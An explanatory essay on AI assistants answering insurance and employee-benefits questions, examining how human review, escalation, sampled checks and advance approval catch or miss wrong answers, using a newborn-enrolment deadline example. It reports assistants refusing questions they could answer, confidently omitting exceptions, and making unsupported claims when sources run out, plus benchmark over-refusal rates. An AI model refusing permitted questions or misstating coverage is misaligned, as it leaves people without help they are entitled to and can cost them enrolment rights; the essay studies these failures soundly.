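# Human Review of AI Answers in Insurance and Employee Benefits: What It Guarantees and What It Does Not

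## What these assistants do and what counts as a wrong answer

Insurers, employers and the firms that run employee benefits now offer assistants that answer questions about coverage, costs and enrolment, such as whether a plan pays for physiotherapy. The assistants run on large language models, the sort of AI system behind ChatGPT, and reply in ordinary sentences. They don't decide claims or set premiums. Firms may also automate those decisions, but they raise other problems. Firms often reassure customers that people review the answers, that staff take over the hard questions and that answers link to their sources. How well those safeguards keep wrong answers from customers depends on how the assistant produces its answers and how they go wrong.

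Many people already ask AI about insurance, though estimates vary with the question. The insurer Prudential Financial, which sells group benefits to employers, surveyed 3,096 full-time US employees for a 2026 study and found that 24 percent used AI for guidance on benefits. One in four distrusted AI, and 49 percent worried about its accuracy and reliability (Human Resources Director, *Employees use AI for benefits guidance but don't trust it yet*, 2026). The broker eHealth asked more than 1,000 Americans a looser question in October 2026, and 48 percent said they had used an AI tool to review health insurance offerings (Casolo, *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans*, 2026). Both companies sell insurance and have an interest in showing that buyers want such tools, so I would treat the numbers as rough.

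Some assistants serve the customer directly. Kathryn Mayer, writing for the human-resources association SHRM in April 2026, quoted Elizabeth Chrane of the benefits broker OneDigital, which tried its tool on the benefits team and then the wider HR team before open enrolment. Chrane said that when enrolment came, the benefits team's inbox was not flooded on Monday morning. This shows that the questions went elsewhere, but not that the answers were right. Other assistants serve staff, such as a call-centre agent or HR officer who asks the assistant the customer's question, reads the reply and passes it on. AI use is common among HR staff too. *HR turns to AI for benefits education as employees do the same* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 57 percent of the more than 300 HR professionals surveyed by InComm Benefits, a payments company, used AI in education or training about benefits.

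A general chatbot differs from both because it does not have the employee's plan documents. It can describe how employer plans usually work, but it cannot look up the terms of this one unless the employee uploads the documents. Mayer noted that employers worry about their benefits data leaking to public tools through such uploads.

### Why one question has several right answers

Nevada PEBP's *Glossary of Health Coverage and Medical Terms* is a standard federal glossary that Nevada's benefits program for public employees gives out. It defines a deductible as the amount a person may have to pay for covered care in a coverage period, usually a year, before the plan begins to pay. In its example, a patient named Jane has a $1,500 deductible, and a doctor's visit costs $125. At the start of the year she pays the full $125. After she has spent $1,500 she pays 20 percent, or $25, and after her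 spending reaches $5,000 she pays nothing for the rest of the year. So "what will a visit cost me?" has three right answers for the same person on the same plan, and an assistant that has the plan's text but not Jane's spending record cannot determine which one applies.

A network is the set of doctors, hospitals and suppliers under contract with the plan. Care outside it usually costs the patient more. A plan year is the 12-month period over which a group plan's benefits run. It may differ from the calendar year, according to the definition of *Plan year* on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance website. A question asked in February about "this year's" deductible may therefore concern terms that took effect the previous July.

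The plan document legally determines what a benefits plan provides; for a policy bought individually, the policy contract does this. Employees more often see the summary plan description, a shorter text that explains what the plan provides and how it operates. Plan administrators must supply it free of charge, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Plan Information*. When an employer changes the plan, participants may receive a revised summary or a separate notice of the changes. A separate notice can lead to outdated answers from an assistant, because a firm can easily load the old summary into its system and forget the notice that amended it.

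Most people can join or change a health plan only during an enrolment window. This is either open enrolment, which comes once a year, or a special enrolment period, which lasts a fixed number of days after an event such as a marriage, a birth or the loss of other coverage.

Gartner (2025) found the same dependence on circumstances in *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, when he trained models to predict whether patients would win appeals against refused coverage. Outcomes depended on facts missing from the case descriptions, such as the jurisdiction, the contract and the patient's medical history, and the rules differed by state, insurer and type of insurance and changed over time. Many descriptions had no correct answer as written. An employee's one-line question to a chat assistant usually contains even less information.

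### How an assistant produces an answer

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The firm splits its documents into passages and stores them. When a question arrives, software finds the passages that best match it and sends them to the language model along with the question. The model then generates a reply using those passages and what it learned in training, so even wording that reads like a quotation is new text.

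A firm can control the search step fairly tightly. Gartner tagged each of the 8,311 documents in his collection, so a caseworker helping a Medicaid patient in New York (Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes) can restrict the search to authoritative legal texts tagged for New York and Medicaid, which excludes Ohio law, for example. But this guarantees only which passages the model receives, and Gartner calls the guarantee's value "tenuous" once a model generates text from them. Even given the right passage, a model can still drop a condition or fill a gap with a rule from another kind of plan. The passage may also be too short, so that it includes a deadline but not the exception that follows.

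### A baby five weeks old

Suppose a parent asks an assistant, five weeks after a birth, whether the baby can still go on the employer's health plan.

Federal law requires employer plans that cover dependents to allow "at least 30 days" after a birth to request enrolment, and cover then runs from the date of birth (Code of Federal Regulations, *Special enrollment periods*, text current to July 2026). The U.S. Department of Labor's *Health Benefits Advisor* gives employees the same 30 days and refers them to the summary plan description for any further rights. On the Marketplace, the government-run exchange where people buy their own insurance, a parent can enrol up to 60 days after the birth and cover can still start on the day of the birth, according to HealthCare.gov's *Special enrollment opportunities*. The same site's entry for *Special Enrollment Period (SEP)* gives both windows within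 a few lines of each other, in a passage that a search is likely to retrieve.

Employers may be more generous than the minimum, and some are. The State of Tennessee's *Special Qualifying Events* sets out a two-stage rule for the state's plan. Federal employees have their own rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Opportunities for employees to enroll or change enrollment; effective dates*. The hospital chain Dignity Health allowed its staff 31 days in 2018, as reported in ProPublica's *How One Employer Stuck a New Mom With a Bill*. For a parent who applies on day 35, the results are these:

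| Coverage | Window after a birth | Application on day 35 | Cover starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer plan at the federal minimum | 30 days | Too late | None |
| Dignity Health, 2018 | 31 days | Too late | None, unless the employer makes an exception |
| State of Tennessee plan | 60 days | In time | First day of the following month |
| Federal employees' plan | 60 days | In time | First day of the pay period of the birth |
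| Marketplace plan | 60 days | In time | Can be the day of birth |

An assistant that mixes up the first and last rows might reply, "Congratulations! You have 60 days from your baby's birth to enroll, and coverage will go back to the date of birth." This reply is fluent, friendly, and true of a Marketplace plan, but it is false for an employee whose plan keeps to the minimum.

On day 35, the answer puts at risk the parent's remaining option, a Marketplace plan, which is open until day 60. It does not lose them the right to enrol through the employer, because that window has already closed. But a parent who believes there is still time, collects the birth certificate and applies to the employer on day 58 will learn of the refusal with two days left to choose a Marketplace plan, or none. After that, the wait for a Marketplace plan lasts until the autumn open enrolment, according to Blue Cross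 and Blue Shield of Oklahoma's *New Baby or Adopting a Child*, though a family that qualifies for Medicaid or the Children's Health Insurance Program can join those at any time. The same reply would do more harm on day 20, because it would lead the parent to give up a right they still had.

A good answer would give the deadline in this employer's plan. If that deadline has passed, it would add that Marketplace enrollment closes on day 60.

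### Kinds of wrong answer

An answer is wrong if it would lead a reasonable person to a false belief about their own coverage, cost, deadline or entitlement, including by leaving something out. An answer can therefore be wrong even if every sentence in it is true. The newborn question illustrates five types of wrong answer.

The clearest kind of wrong answer is a false statement. For example, "You can add a baby only at the yearly open enrolment" contradicts the federal rule for almost any employer plan that covers children.

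Perhaps more often, the assistant gives a real rule that belongs to another plan or another year. The 60-day reply used a rule from the wrong plan. An example of a rule from the wrong year comes from the pandemic, when federal rules made employers' plans disregard an "outbreak period" beginning on 1 March 2020 when they counted enrolment deadlines, as Thomson Reuters' *How Long Are the Extended HIPAA Special Enrollment Periods* explains. An employee with a five-week-old baby in 2021 therefore generally still had time to enrol. That period ended on 10 July 2023 and plans could return to their normal deadlines, according to The Salus Group's *HIPAA Special Enrollment Rights* (2024). A genuine 2021 bulletin left in the document store would still supply the old answer.

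An answer can also leave out an exception. On day 35, "yes, you have 60 days" is a correct answer to a Tennessee state employee, but it omits that the 30-day limit for backdated cover has passed. The plan will pay nothing towards the baby's care before the first of the next month, which a parent with a child in intensive care would want to hear first.

Another kind of wrong answer cites a source that does not support it. People make this mistake too. Georgetown University's *We just had a baby*, an entry in an online guide for people who help others enrol, gives parents 60 days to request enrolment in employer coverage and cites a federal regulation, 29 C.F.R. § 2590.701-6. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Health Benefits Advisor for Employers* cites the same regulation for a period of at least 30 days. The Georgetown guide has a notice that it has not been updated for 2025 enrolment, but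 an assistant that retrieved the entry could repeat the figure and citation without the notice. Official pages also contain errors. One of Tennessee's worked examples puts a form received on 15 July, 30 days after a birth on 15 June, in the band for days 31 to 60.

The last type is the needless refusal, where the assistant declines a question that its stored documents answer. Unlike the other types, a refusal need not state anything false, but it counts as wrong when it leaves the person believing that nothing is urgent. At the conference session Mayer covered, Rohan D'Souza, whose company Avante sells AI tools for benefits, said that often 30 to 40 percent of employees' questions come outside working hours. A parent who asks on the Friday evening of day 28 and gets only "please contact your HR department" will reach that department on Monday, day 31.

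### Errors that can be undone and errors that cannot

If an assistant misstates a deductible and someone corrects it before the appointment, the customer loses a little time. Bad advice about which plan to choose can have longer effects. The broker HUB International (2019) reminded employers that employees cannot change their health plan elections during the plan year unless a qualifying event occurs, so an employee who picks the wrong plan may have to keep it for twelve months.

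The consequences of missing a deadline vary more, because some schemes allow late enrolment. *Understanding Special Enrollment Periods* (2026), from CMS, the federal agency that oversees the Marketplace, lists misinformation from an insurer, agent, broker or official enrolment helper among the grounds for a new enrolment period. A federal employee who missed the date for reasons beyond their control gets another 60 days once the employing office accepts the explanation. An employee of a private company may have to depend on the employer's goodwill.

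Lauren Bard, a nurse at a Dignity Health hospital, gave birth to a daughter about three months early in September 2018. Three days later she telephoned Anthem Blue Cross, the insurer that administered her plan. By her account, both Anthem and the hospital's billing department assured her that the baby was covered. Apparently neither mentioned that she had to enrol the child on her employer's website within 31 days, and she learned of the rule eight days after the deadline. Dignity refused two written appeals, telling her that tax regulations and the plan's terms ruled out an exception, and she received a bill for $898,984.57. An official at the Department of Labor told ProPublica that plans can make exceptions if they apply them equally. Dignity added the baby, with cover backdated to her birth, only after Bard posted the bill on Facebook and a reporter called.

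People, not an AI, gave Bard the assurance, but a confident yes that leaves out a condition is also the error to fear from an AI assistant. Through day 31, anyone who noticed the mistake could have corrected it by sending her to the website. By day 39, sending her there would not have helped without an exception from her employer, which took about a year to get.

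## Four arrangements that are all called "human in the loop"

Whether anyone notices an answer like the one Bard received, and notices in time, depends on where a firm has placed its people. Firms use "human in the loop" for at least four different placements.

In review before sending, a person reads each AI draft and may change it before the customer sees it. Under escalation, the assistant answers on its own and passes a question or conversation to a person only when the customer asks or a rule requires it. In a sampled check, a person grades some of the answers that customers have already received. In advance approval, people choose the documents, write the rules and test the assistant before any customer uses it. Once they release it, it answers alone.

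| Arrangement | Answers a person sees | When | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | Every draft | Before the customer does | The answer itself |
| Escalation | Those in conversations that reach staff, if the staff member reads back | After the assistant has replied, unless a rule sends the question on first | The rest of the conversation, and any earlier answer the person notices |
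| Sampled check | The graded share | After the customer does | Future answers; this customer's only if the firm gets back in touch |
| Advance approval | Test answers | Before release | Documents, rules, and whether to release at all |

Firms often combine these arrangements, and their wording can leave unclear which one they mean. When UnitedHealthcare (2026) launched its assistant, Avery, it promised "human expertise guiding output", which could describe any of the four. Such statements come from companies selling a product, so they are decent evidence of what a firm designed and promised but weak evidence of what its staff do when busy.

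### Review before sending

The best-known example is Allstate, the American car and home insurer. *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (Kell, 2025) reported that all 14,000 staff who investigate claims were using a writing tool that 50 employees had tried first. Allstate was sending customers 50,000 messages a day. The next month its chief information officer, Zulfi Jeevanjee, told the Wall Street Journal that claims agents still looked at the emails "just to make sure they're accurate, but they're not writing them anymore". InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says* (2025), which relayed the interview, reported that OpenAI's GPT models wrote nearly all of the claims emails.

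Published figures for the number of staff involved differ, partly because they count different people. Kell's 14,000 are the employees who investigate claims. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025) reports that Allstate's chief executive, Tom Wilson, spoke of 15,000 customer service agents. InvestmentNews gave 23,000 "representatives", which is the least reliable figure because the Journal later corrected its count of representatives. All three figures imply an average of between two and four messages per person per day, so volume alone should leave time to read each one. But the average doesn't show the workload in the week after a hailstorm, and these employees also have claims to investigate.

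Allstate disputes that the arrangement is review. A spokesperson told Tangermann, in *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec*, that employees draft and send all customer emails and "can choose to use AI tools to help improve clarity". The Journal corrected the headcount and the name of a supplier, but not Jeevanjee's description. The two accounts describe different jobs. An employee who writes the email and asks the AI to polish it starts from their own view of the facts and only needs to check that the polishing did not alter them, whereas one who receives a finished draft has to find the mistakes in text they did not write. Larridin's *Allstate AI Adoption Tracker* (2026), a secondary compilation, describes every claims adjuster's email as "reviewed or generated" by AI, which is consistent with either account.

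The benefits Allstate described concern style. In its example, an employee had written "UPP inventory list" and the AI wrote "Unscheduled Personal Property inventory list". The full name helps the customer, but it does not show whether the customer needed to send that list.

There are newer statements from 2026, but they don't settle how many people check the emails. On Allstate's April earnings call Wilson remarked that generative AI "does millions of e-mails for us", without saying who reads them first. Since then the company has talked more about systems that deal with customers directly:

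- In August it was still building ALLIE, its own AI platform, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate Introduces Large Language Model, ALLIE*. Wilson said that one component "will handle all customer interactions", as CIO Dive (2026) reported.
- By November ALLIE was handling "millions of service calls", in Wilson's words to investors, which appear in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026).
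- Allstate has also launched a customer service agent, Ask Allstate, and plans a personal assistant for early 2027, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*.

Jeevanjee had expected something like this. He told Kell in January 2025 that the company would at some point be comfortable letting AI hold the conversation, with "the human in the background". A human in the background does not review messages before they are sent. A customer who read in 2025 that Allstate's staff check its emails should not assume that anyone now checks Ask Allstate's answers.

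In employee benefits, the vendor Avante recommends the same arrangement as a first step. In *Rolling out benefits navigation AI?*, Bardaro advises employers to connect the assistant to the HR inbox, where it drafts replies that the benefits team reviews and sends. She calls this the "crawl" stage and writes that it "removes risk". It also lets the team come to trust the drafts by watching them. She suggests that staff then redirect employees to the AI when they ask a question it can handle, so that employees get used to asking the AI first.

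So the review in this plan ends when the team feels confident, and a run of good drafts on common questions can produce that confidence well before rare questions come up. Bardaro credits one rollout with saving 4,500 hours in its first year. Presumably HR staff saved some of those hours by no longer reading the answers. An employer told that its team will review every draft should ask how long the review will last.

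### Escalation

Avery is the largest deployment described here. When it launched in March 2026, it was open to about 6.5 million members of employer plans and 160,000 people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealthcare planned to reach 20.5 million members by the end of the year. Avery answers questions at any hour about coverage, costs, plan balances and claim status, and its answers go straight to the member.

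UnitedHealthcare says a person comes in when "a live call is needed or requested". Avery then transfers the member to an advocate, the company's name for its service staff, with a synopsis so that the member does not have to start again. The company adds that 90 percent of the time members have not required an advocate, but this is a containment rate and doesn't measure accuracy. A request is easy to recognise, but need is harder because some rule or model has to decide when a member who hasn't asked for help should get it.

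The synopsis saves everyone time, but it also determines what the advocate sees. UnitedHealthcare's *Meet Avery*, a page for employers and brokers, lists summaries of members' interactions as one of the benefits for advocates. An advocate who reads a summary may never see the sentence in which Avery got the deadline wrong. If the summary repeats the mistake as background ("member is within the enrolment window"), the advocate may assume it is correct.

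Flimp, which makes benefits guides for employers, uses a narrower trigger. The company promises that its chatbot "routes unanswered questions to designated HR contact, so nothing falls through the cracks" (Flimp, 2025). That works when the chatbot detects that it cannot answer a question, but the rule would not send HR a question the chatbot has answered wrongly, because the software treats that question as answered.

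At the broker eHealth, the transfer is a planned part of the call. *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) reports that the company's voice agent, Alice, prescreens Medicare callers. The yearly enrolment period lasts about 54 days, and the company had struggled with the number of calls. Alice then passes "qualified leads" live to agents licensed by the states to sell insurance, along with the context of the call, according to *How eHealth Elevated the Medicare Experience with Always-On Voice AI* by Regal, which supplies Alice.

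This limits the harm Alice can do, since a licensed person takes over before the caller chooses a plan. But a caller whom Alice wrongly screens out does not reach the agent who might have noticed the mistake. Alice's job has also grown since the pilot, which began in early 2025 with after-hours Medicare inquiries, according to Qorus' *eHealth launches AI voice agents to transform health insurance shopping experience* (2025). By that November, eHealth (2025) was using Alice for calls from people who had already enrolled, including questions about application status. On those calls Alice gives the answer, and a person joins only if something prompts a transfer.

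### Sampled checks

Atul Kumar, who runs product and AI at eHealth, has advised call centres to combine manual review of calls with AI analysis of what callers want, to run controlled comparisons of scripts and prompts, and to refine a voice agent before giving it more calls (Kumar, 2025). If people review only some of the calls, the manual review is a sampled check. It can improve the next version of the agent, but the caller already has the answer by the time anyone reviews the call. The firm must decide separately whether to ring the caller back.

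UnitedHealthcare may do something similar with Avery. A spokesperson said that the company measures quality by accuracy, completeness, resolution and time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare launches Avery, a generative AI companion for members*. Accuracy and completeness are the right things to measure, because an answer can mislead by leaving something out. But it is unclear from this list whether people or software grade the answers, or how many they grade.

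Customers' ratings don't count as a sampled check, because a grader has to know, or look up, what the plan provides. Flimp has announced thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a coming feature, and Regal's *AI Agents for Health & Life Insurance Screening and Enrollment* advertises that 77 percent of eHealth's callers rated the agent "exceptional". A parent who is told that there are 60 days to enrol a baby will probably press thumbs-up whether or not the plan allows that long.

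### Advance approval

All of these assistants have had some form of advance approval, in which people make decisions about documents, rules and tests before release. This arrangement scales best because the work does not grow with each question.

In the first arrangement, people approve the documents a chatbot uses. Flimp, for example, describes its chatbot as a closed system "trained only on approved content". That content is a core set of common terms and definitions, plus the PDFs, web pages and links that each employer adds. Only the set of documents is closed, because the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

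Besides leaving out bad documents, someone has to label each document with its plan and year, decide which one prevails when the summary and the plan document disagree, and make sure that a notice of changes replaces the old passage. An accurate document can also cause trouble. For example, an approver might well include, as a common definition, the HealthCare.gov glossary entry that gives both the 30-day and the 60-day window.

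The rules come next, and some of them block topics. Flimp, for example, promises safeguards against "offering advice or speculative responses". In benefits, the line between fact and advice is hard to draw. "Does the plan cover physiotherapy?" is a question of fact and "which plan should I pick?" is a request for advice, but "is it worth adding my baby before the end of the month?" is both. The assistant will give advice it shouldn't if the rule is too loose, and refuse needlessly if it is too tight.

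Other rules fix the wording. Regal gives eHealth "say exactly" steps, where Alice must speak a set text. The firm's lawyers can read that text in advance, so this is the only case in which advance approval lets a person see the exact words the customer will hear. Kumar told Vartabedian's audience that there are "very strict rules" about what a company may say in these conversations, and a fixed text is clearly the right tool for compulsory disclosures. It guarantees the wording, but the software must still choose the right step for the words to suit the caller.

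Then people test the assistant. Bardaro advises giving it to the most sceptical person in HR. One HR leader spent two weeks asking it about obscure plan provisions and trying to make it invent things, and became its strongest advocate. This test is sensible and better than a vendor's demonstration, but it covers only the questions of one person who knows the plan's vocabulary. An employee who doesn't know the term "special enrolment" will phrase the question differently, and the search may then find different passages.

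UnitedHealthcare's spokesperson described a more systematic process to Fierce Healthcare, in which the company builds patterns from advocates' conversations and calls, then has the bots "fine-tuned" until they answer questions correctly. If the developers adjust the system until it gets the test questions right, a perfect score on those questions shows little about how it will answer others. To find that out, they would need a second set of questions that nobody used for tuning. UnitedHealthcare may well have such a set, though the description does not include one.

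The tests also cover only the version tested. Avante offers one assistant that uses only what the employee chooses to tell it, and another that gets the employee's location, dependents and chosen plan from the HR system. Bardaro recommends starting with the first. If an employer tests that one and later connects the HR system, the answers should be better informed, but the earlier tests did not cover them.

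In the last arrangement, someone approves the system itself. Avery operates under UnitedHealthcare's responsible use policy, and an internal AI Review Board reviews and approves it. A board like this can refuse a release, delay it or limit what the assistant may discuss. But it bases those decisions on evidence from the developers, and it does not see what Avery tells individual members.

#### When the plan changes after the tests

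Benefits plans change at least once a year, so approval regularly goes out of date. Suppose an employer raises its deductible from $1,500 to $2,000 on 1 January. If nobody loads the new plan document, the assistant will keep answering $1,500, as it did when it passed its tests. If somebody does load it, the assistant will be answering from text it hasn't been tested on, and may still find the old passage and use that instead.

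Flimp's chatbot "syncs automatically" when the employer edits its Flimp website, so that responses stay current "without manual effort". This prevents outdated answers if the change is made on that website, but not if it is in a PDF uploaded separately. Typing errors on the website also pass automatically into the chatbot's answers.

The alternative is to run the test questions again after every change. Someone has to correct the expected answers first, or the tests will mark a new, correct answer as wrong. The tests also need to be rerun when the supplier changes the language model, which can alter answers even though no document has changed. Sometimes the rule changes while the employer's document stays the same, as happened when the federal government suspended enrolment deadlines in the pandemic, so no edit to a document would prompt anyone to test again.

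Timing makes this worse. Bardaro advises employers to launch two or three months before open enrolment, so that employees get used to the assistant while the stakes are low. This is a good way to build the habit, but questions at open enrolment mostly concern next year's plan, whose documents may not have existed when the sceptic did her two weeks of testing.

### The argument, premise by premise

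Firms offer the reassurance that wrong answers do not reach the customer, because a human is in the loop. For this argument to hold for any given wrong answer, five premises must be true.

1. A person sees the answer.
2. The person sees it before the customer acts on it.
3. The person can recognise the error.
4. The person has the time and the authority to fix it.
5. The fix is right.

The second premise is already generous to the firm. An answer that staff correct an hour later has, strictly speaking, reached the customer, but it did little harm if the customer did nothing in that hour.

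A firm can secure some of these through system design, but the others depend on how people perform, and the firm can establish them only with evidence.

| Premise | Review before sending | Escalation | Sampled check | Advance approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sees the answer | By design | Needs evidence, and fails if nothing triggers a transfer | By design, for the sample only | Fails, except for fixed wording |
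| 2. Before the customer acts | By design | Needs evidence | Needs evidence; the design works against it | By design for fixed wording; otherwise does not arise |
| 3. Recognises the error | Needs evidence | Needs evidence | Needs evidence | Needs evidence, from tests |
| 4. Time and authority | Authority by design, time needs evidence | Needs evidence | Needs evidence | Needs evidence |
| 5. The fix is right | Needs evidence | Needs evidence | Needs evidence | Needs evidence |

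Review before sending is the only arrangement that secures the first two premises for every answer, and no arrangement secures the third or the fifth. Even with review before sending, "by design" assumes that the reviewer reads the draft before approving it.

The fourth premise is easy to overestimate. An HR officer can change a draft, and an advocate can tell a member that Avery was mistaken, but they may be unable to reopen an enrolment window that has closed, which was Bard's problem.

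Because all five have to hold together, modest failures add up. Take 1,000 drafts under review before sending, and suppose that 50 are wrong. The reviewers recognise 40 of the 50, have the time and authority to change 36, and get 34 of those changes right. These numbers are invented, but none of them describes a careless team. The correction rate is 34 out of 50, or 68 percent, and 16 wrong answers still reach customers. Reviewers can also spoil a draft that was right. If they do so twice, 18 answers in 1,000 are wrong, a residual error rate of 1.8 percent. In general,

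residual error rate = e × (1 − c) + s

where e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c is the correction rate, and s is the share of all drafts that reviewers change from right to wrong. With e = 0.05, c = 0.68 and s = 0.002 this gives 0.018. Review has cut the errors by nearly two thirds, which is well worth having and is still not what the reassurance promises. Under a sampled check of 5 percent, a perfect grader would see two or three of the 50 wrong answers, all of them after the customer did.

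### The newborn question under each arrangement

In the earlier example, a parent asks on day 35 whether the baby can still join the employer's plan. The plan allows only the federal minimum of 30 days, but the assistant replies that the parent has 60.

With review before sending, the reply goes to the HR inbox as a draft. An officer who knows the plan's rule strikes out the 60 days and points the parent to the Marketplace, with 25 days to spare. An officer who half remembers a 60-day rule, which does exist, may take the draft as confirmation and send it. Review also takes time. If the parent had written on day 29 and a correct draft had waited two days in the queue, the reply would have arrived after the window closed.

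Under escalation, the parent has received a clear answer, so they have no reason to ask for a person and Flimp's rule for unanswered questions would not apply. A more helpful rule would send every question about a birth, a marriage or lost coverage to staff before the assistant replies. Without it, the parent might still reach an advocate by accident, perhaps by asking how to get a birth certificate quickly, but the advocate would then have to question the deadline, not just help with the certificate.

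A sampled check of one conversation in twenty would most likely miss this one. If the grader did see it on day 45, a telephone call to the parent could still save the Marketplace option. By day 65 both windows have closed, and the grader can only help later parents.

With advance approval, the outcome depends on what people did months earlier. Perhaps a tester asked "what is the deadline to add a newborn?", the assistant found the right page and replied "30 days", and the tester moved on. But when the parent asks whether it's too late to put a five-week-old on the insurance, the search finds the federal glossary instead. If the approvers had foreseen the question, they could have written a fixed answer that gives the plan's 30 days and the Marketplace's 60, which would serve this parent well. If the employer then extends its window to 60 days in January and nobody edits the text, the next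 parent who asks on day 35 will hear that it is too late, and may give up a right they still have.

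## Handing a question to a person: what escalation catches and misses

Suppose an employer cuts its physiotherapy cover from 30 visits a year to 20, but last year's summary is still in the assistant's document store. An employee with a bad shoulder asks how many visits the plan covers. The assistant replies, "Your plan covers 30 physiotherapy visits per year." The answer is wrong but fluent and confident, and the employee has no reason to doubt it.

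Under escalation, a person sees this answer only if one of five triggers passes the conversation to them: the customer asks for a person, the topic is on the escalation list, the search finds nothing, the model's reported confidence is low, or a second model flags the answer. Probably none of these would happen here unless someone had put physiotherapy on the list.

### How good a trigger has to be

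Coverage is the share of questions that the assistant answers itself, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Escalating more questions always lowers coverage, but it lowers the selective error rate only if the assistant would have got those questions wrong more often than the ones it still answers.

Take 1,000 questions, of which the assistant would get 80 wrong, and suppose the firm escalates 100. Coverage is then 90 percent. If the choice of those 100 has nothing to do with error, they will include about 8 of the wrong answers. The other 72 go out among 900 answers, which is a selective error rate of 8 percent, the same as with no escalation at all. If the escalated questions are three times as likely as average to be wrong, staff get 24 of the wrong answers and 56 go out, a rate of 6.2 percent. In general,

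selective error rate = e × (1 − kq) / (1 − q)

where e is the share of all questions the assistant would get wrong, q is the share escalated, and k is how many times likelier than average an escalated question is to be wrong. To reach 1 percent at the same coverage, the trigger would have to pick out 71 of the 80 wrong answers, which means a k of nearly 9. All of this counts an escalated question as caught, so it also assumes that the person who takes it answers correctly.

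### The customer asks for a person

This trigger is worth having because an employee who gets a refusal, or a reply that plainly misses the question, knows something is wrong and can ask for help. Escalation therefore handles needless refusals better than any other kind of wrong answer, provided someone is on duty. A good handover, such as the synopsis Avery gives advocates, also helps someone who has already spent twenty minutes explaining a disputed bill.

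But people ask for help when they doubt an answer, and the employee who read "30 visits" has no doubts. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with questions about British government services, including state benefits. The study used a set of 22,066 questions and answers, built from the government's website, to test 11 models. The models seldom declined to answer, and a wrong answer could cause severe harm that was "likely invisible" to the person who had asked.

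Insurance customers may also distrust AI mainly for bigger tasks. Insurance Business' *Insurers are bullish on AI, but policyholders want a human on standby* (2026) covered a study involving Hi Marley, which sells messaging software to insurers. Policyholders were fine with AI for general questions, but trust dropped to 45 percent for filing a claim. The number of physiotherapy visits is a general question, so few people would probably ask for a person to answer it.

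### The topic is on a list

A list sends questions to staff based on their topic, regardless of how the assistant answers. If physiotherapy were on it, staff would get the employee's question however confident the assistant was. A list is therefore the best of the five at catching fluent wrong answers, but it also sends staff every question on the topic that the assistant would have answered correctly.

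*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) decides which questions to escalate by comparing the cost of a handover with the expected cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs w and the assistant has a probability p of being right, letting it answer costs (1 − p) × w on average. If a handover costs h, escalating is cheaper whenever p is below 1 − h/w. For example, if a handover costs $10 and an error costs $40 to put right, the assistant should answer if it is at least 75 percent likely to be right. If the error is a missed enrolment deadline that costs a family $10,000, the assistant would need to be at least 99.9 percent likely to be right.

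Those dollar amounts are invented, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish 99.9 percent for a single answer. So sending all deadline questions to staff is reasonable even if the assistant gets most of them right. This might prevent the worst harm while barely changing the selective error rate, which counts every error equally.

A list of topics to escalate misses questions on topics that nobody put on it and questions whose topic the software fails to recognise. For example, the software may not recognise "My wife is due on Friday, anything I need to do?" as a question about birth and enrolment, because it mentions neither.

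*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested a related skill, telling whether a question falls within an assistant's job. The researchers wrote instructions for 21 assistants, listing permitted subjects, forbidden subjects and a set sentence for refusals. One assistant, PolicyBuddy, explains health insurance coverage, deductibles and claims. Each assistant got 50 questions it should accept and 3,351 exam questions it should refuse, on subjects such as virology and world religions. The researchers then had a model disguise the exam questions as work in the assistant's field, for instance by presenting the possible answers as claim categories. The results below are for English and are averaged over the assistants.

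| Model | Proper questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Few employees disguise their questions, so the results for plain questions matter more here. The best models of 2025 did well on these, but the cheaper ones were erratic. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly everything, while GPT-4o mini turned away more than a third of the questions it should have answered. Customers usually can't tell which model a firm has bought.

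Lei and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a reminder after each question to go back to the instructions, but the effects were also uneven. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 refused 85 percent of the disguised questions and still accepted 98 percent of the proper ones, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reject over 40 percent of proper questions. After an HR assistant running on Llama 3.3 had answered one disguised question, its refusals of undisguised off-topic questions fell from 99.6 to 53 percent, although Gemma 3 showed no such fall.

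The test measures whether an assistant stays within its subject, not whether its answers are accurate. PolicyBuddy is supposed to answer coverage questions, so it could get a perfect score and still wrongly tell the employee "30 visits".

### The search finds nothing

If the document store has nothing on a question, the assistant should say so and pass the question to a person. Models can do the first part if instructed to. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested two models on three-part questions, using short reference texts that often covered only one or two of the parts. When the prompt only labeled the text as reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71 percent of the missing parts, and Llama 3.1 (8B) about 90 percent. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to admit where it ran out lowered the rates to 0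 and 6 percent. This was a small pilot with 30 cases, but an employer could reasonably ask a vendor whether its assistant has such an instruction.

A search for the best-matching passages nearly always returns something. If an employee asks whether the plan covers physiotherapy, for how many visits, and whether a doctor must refer them, the search may find a passage on visits and nothing on referrals. A rule that escalates only when the search returns nothing would not send this question to a person.

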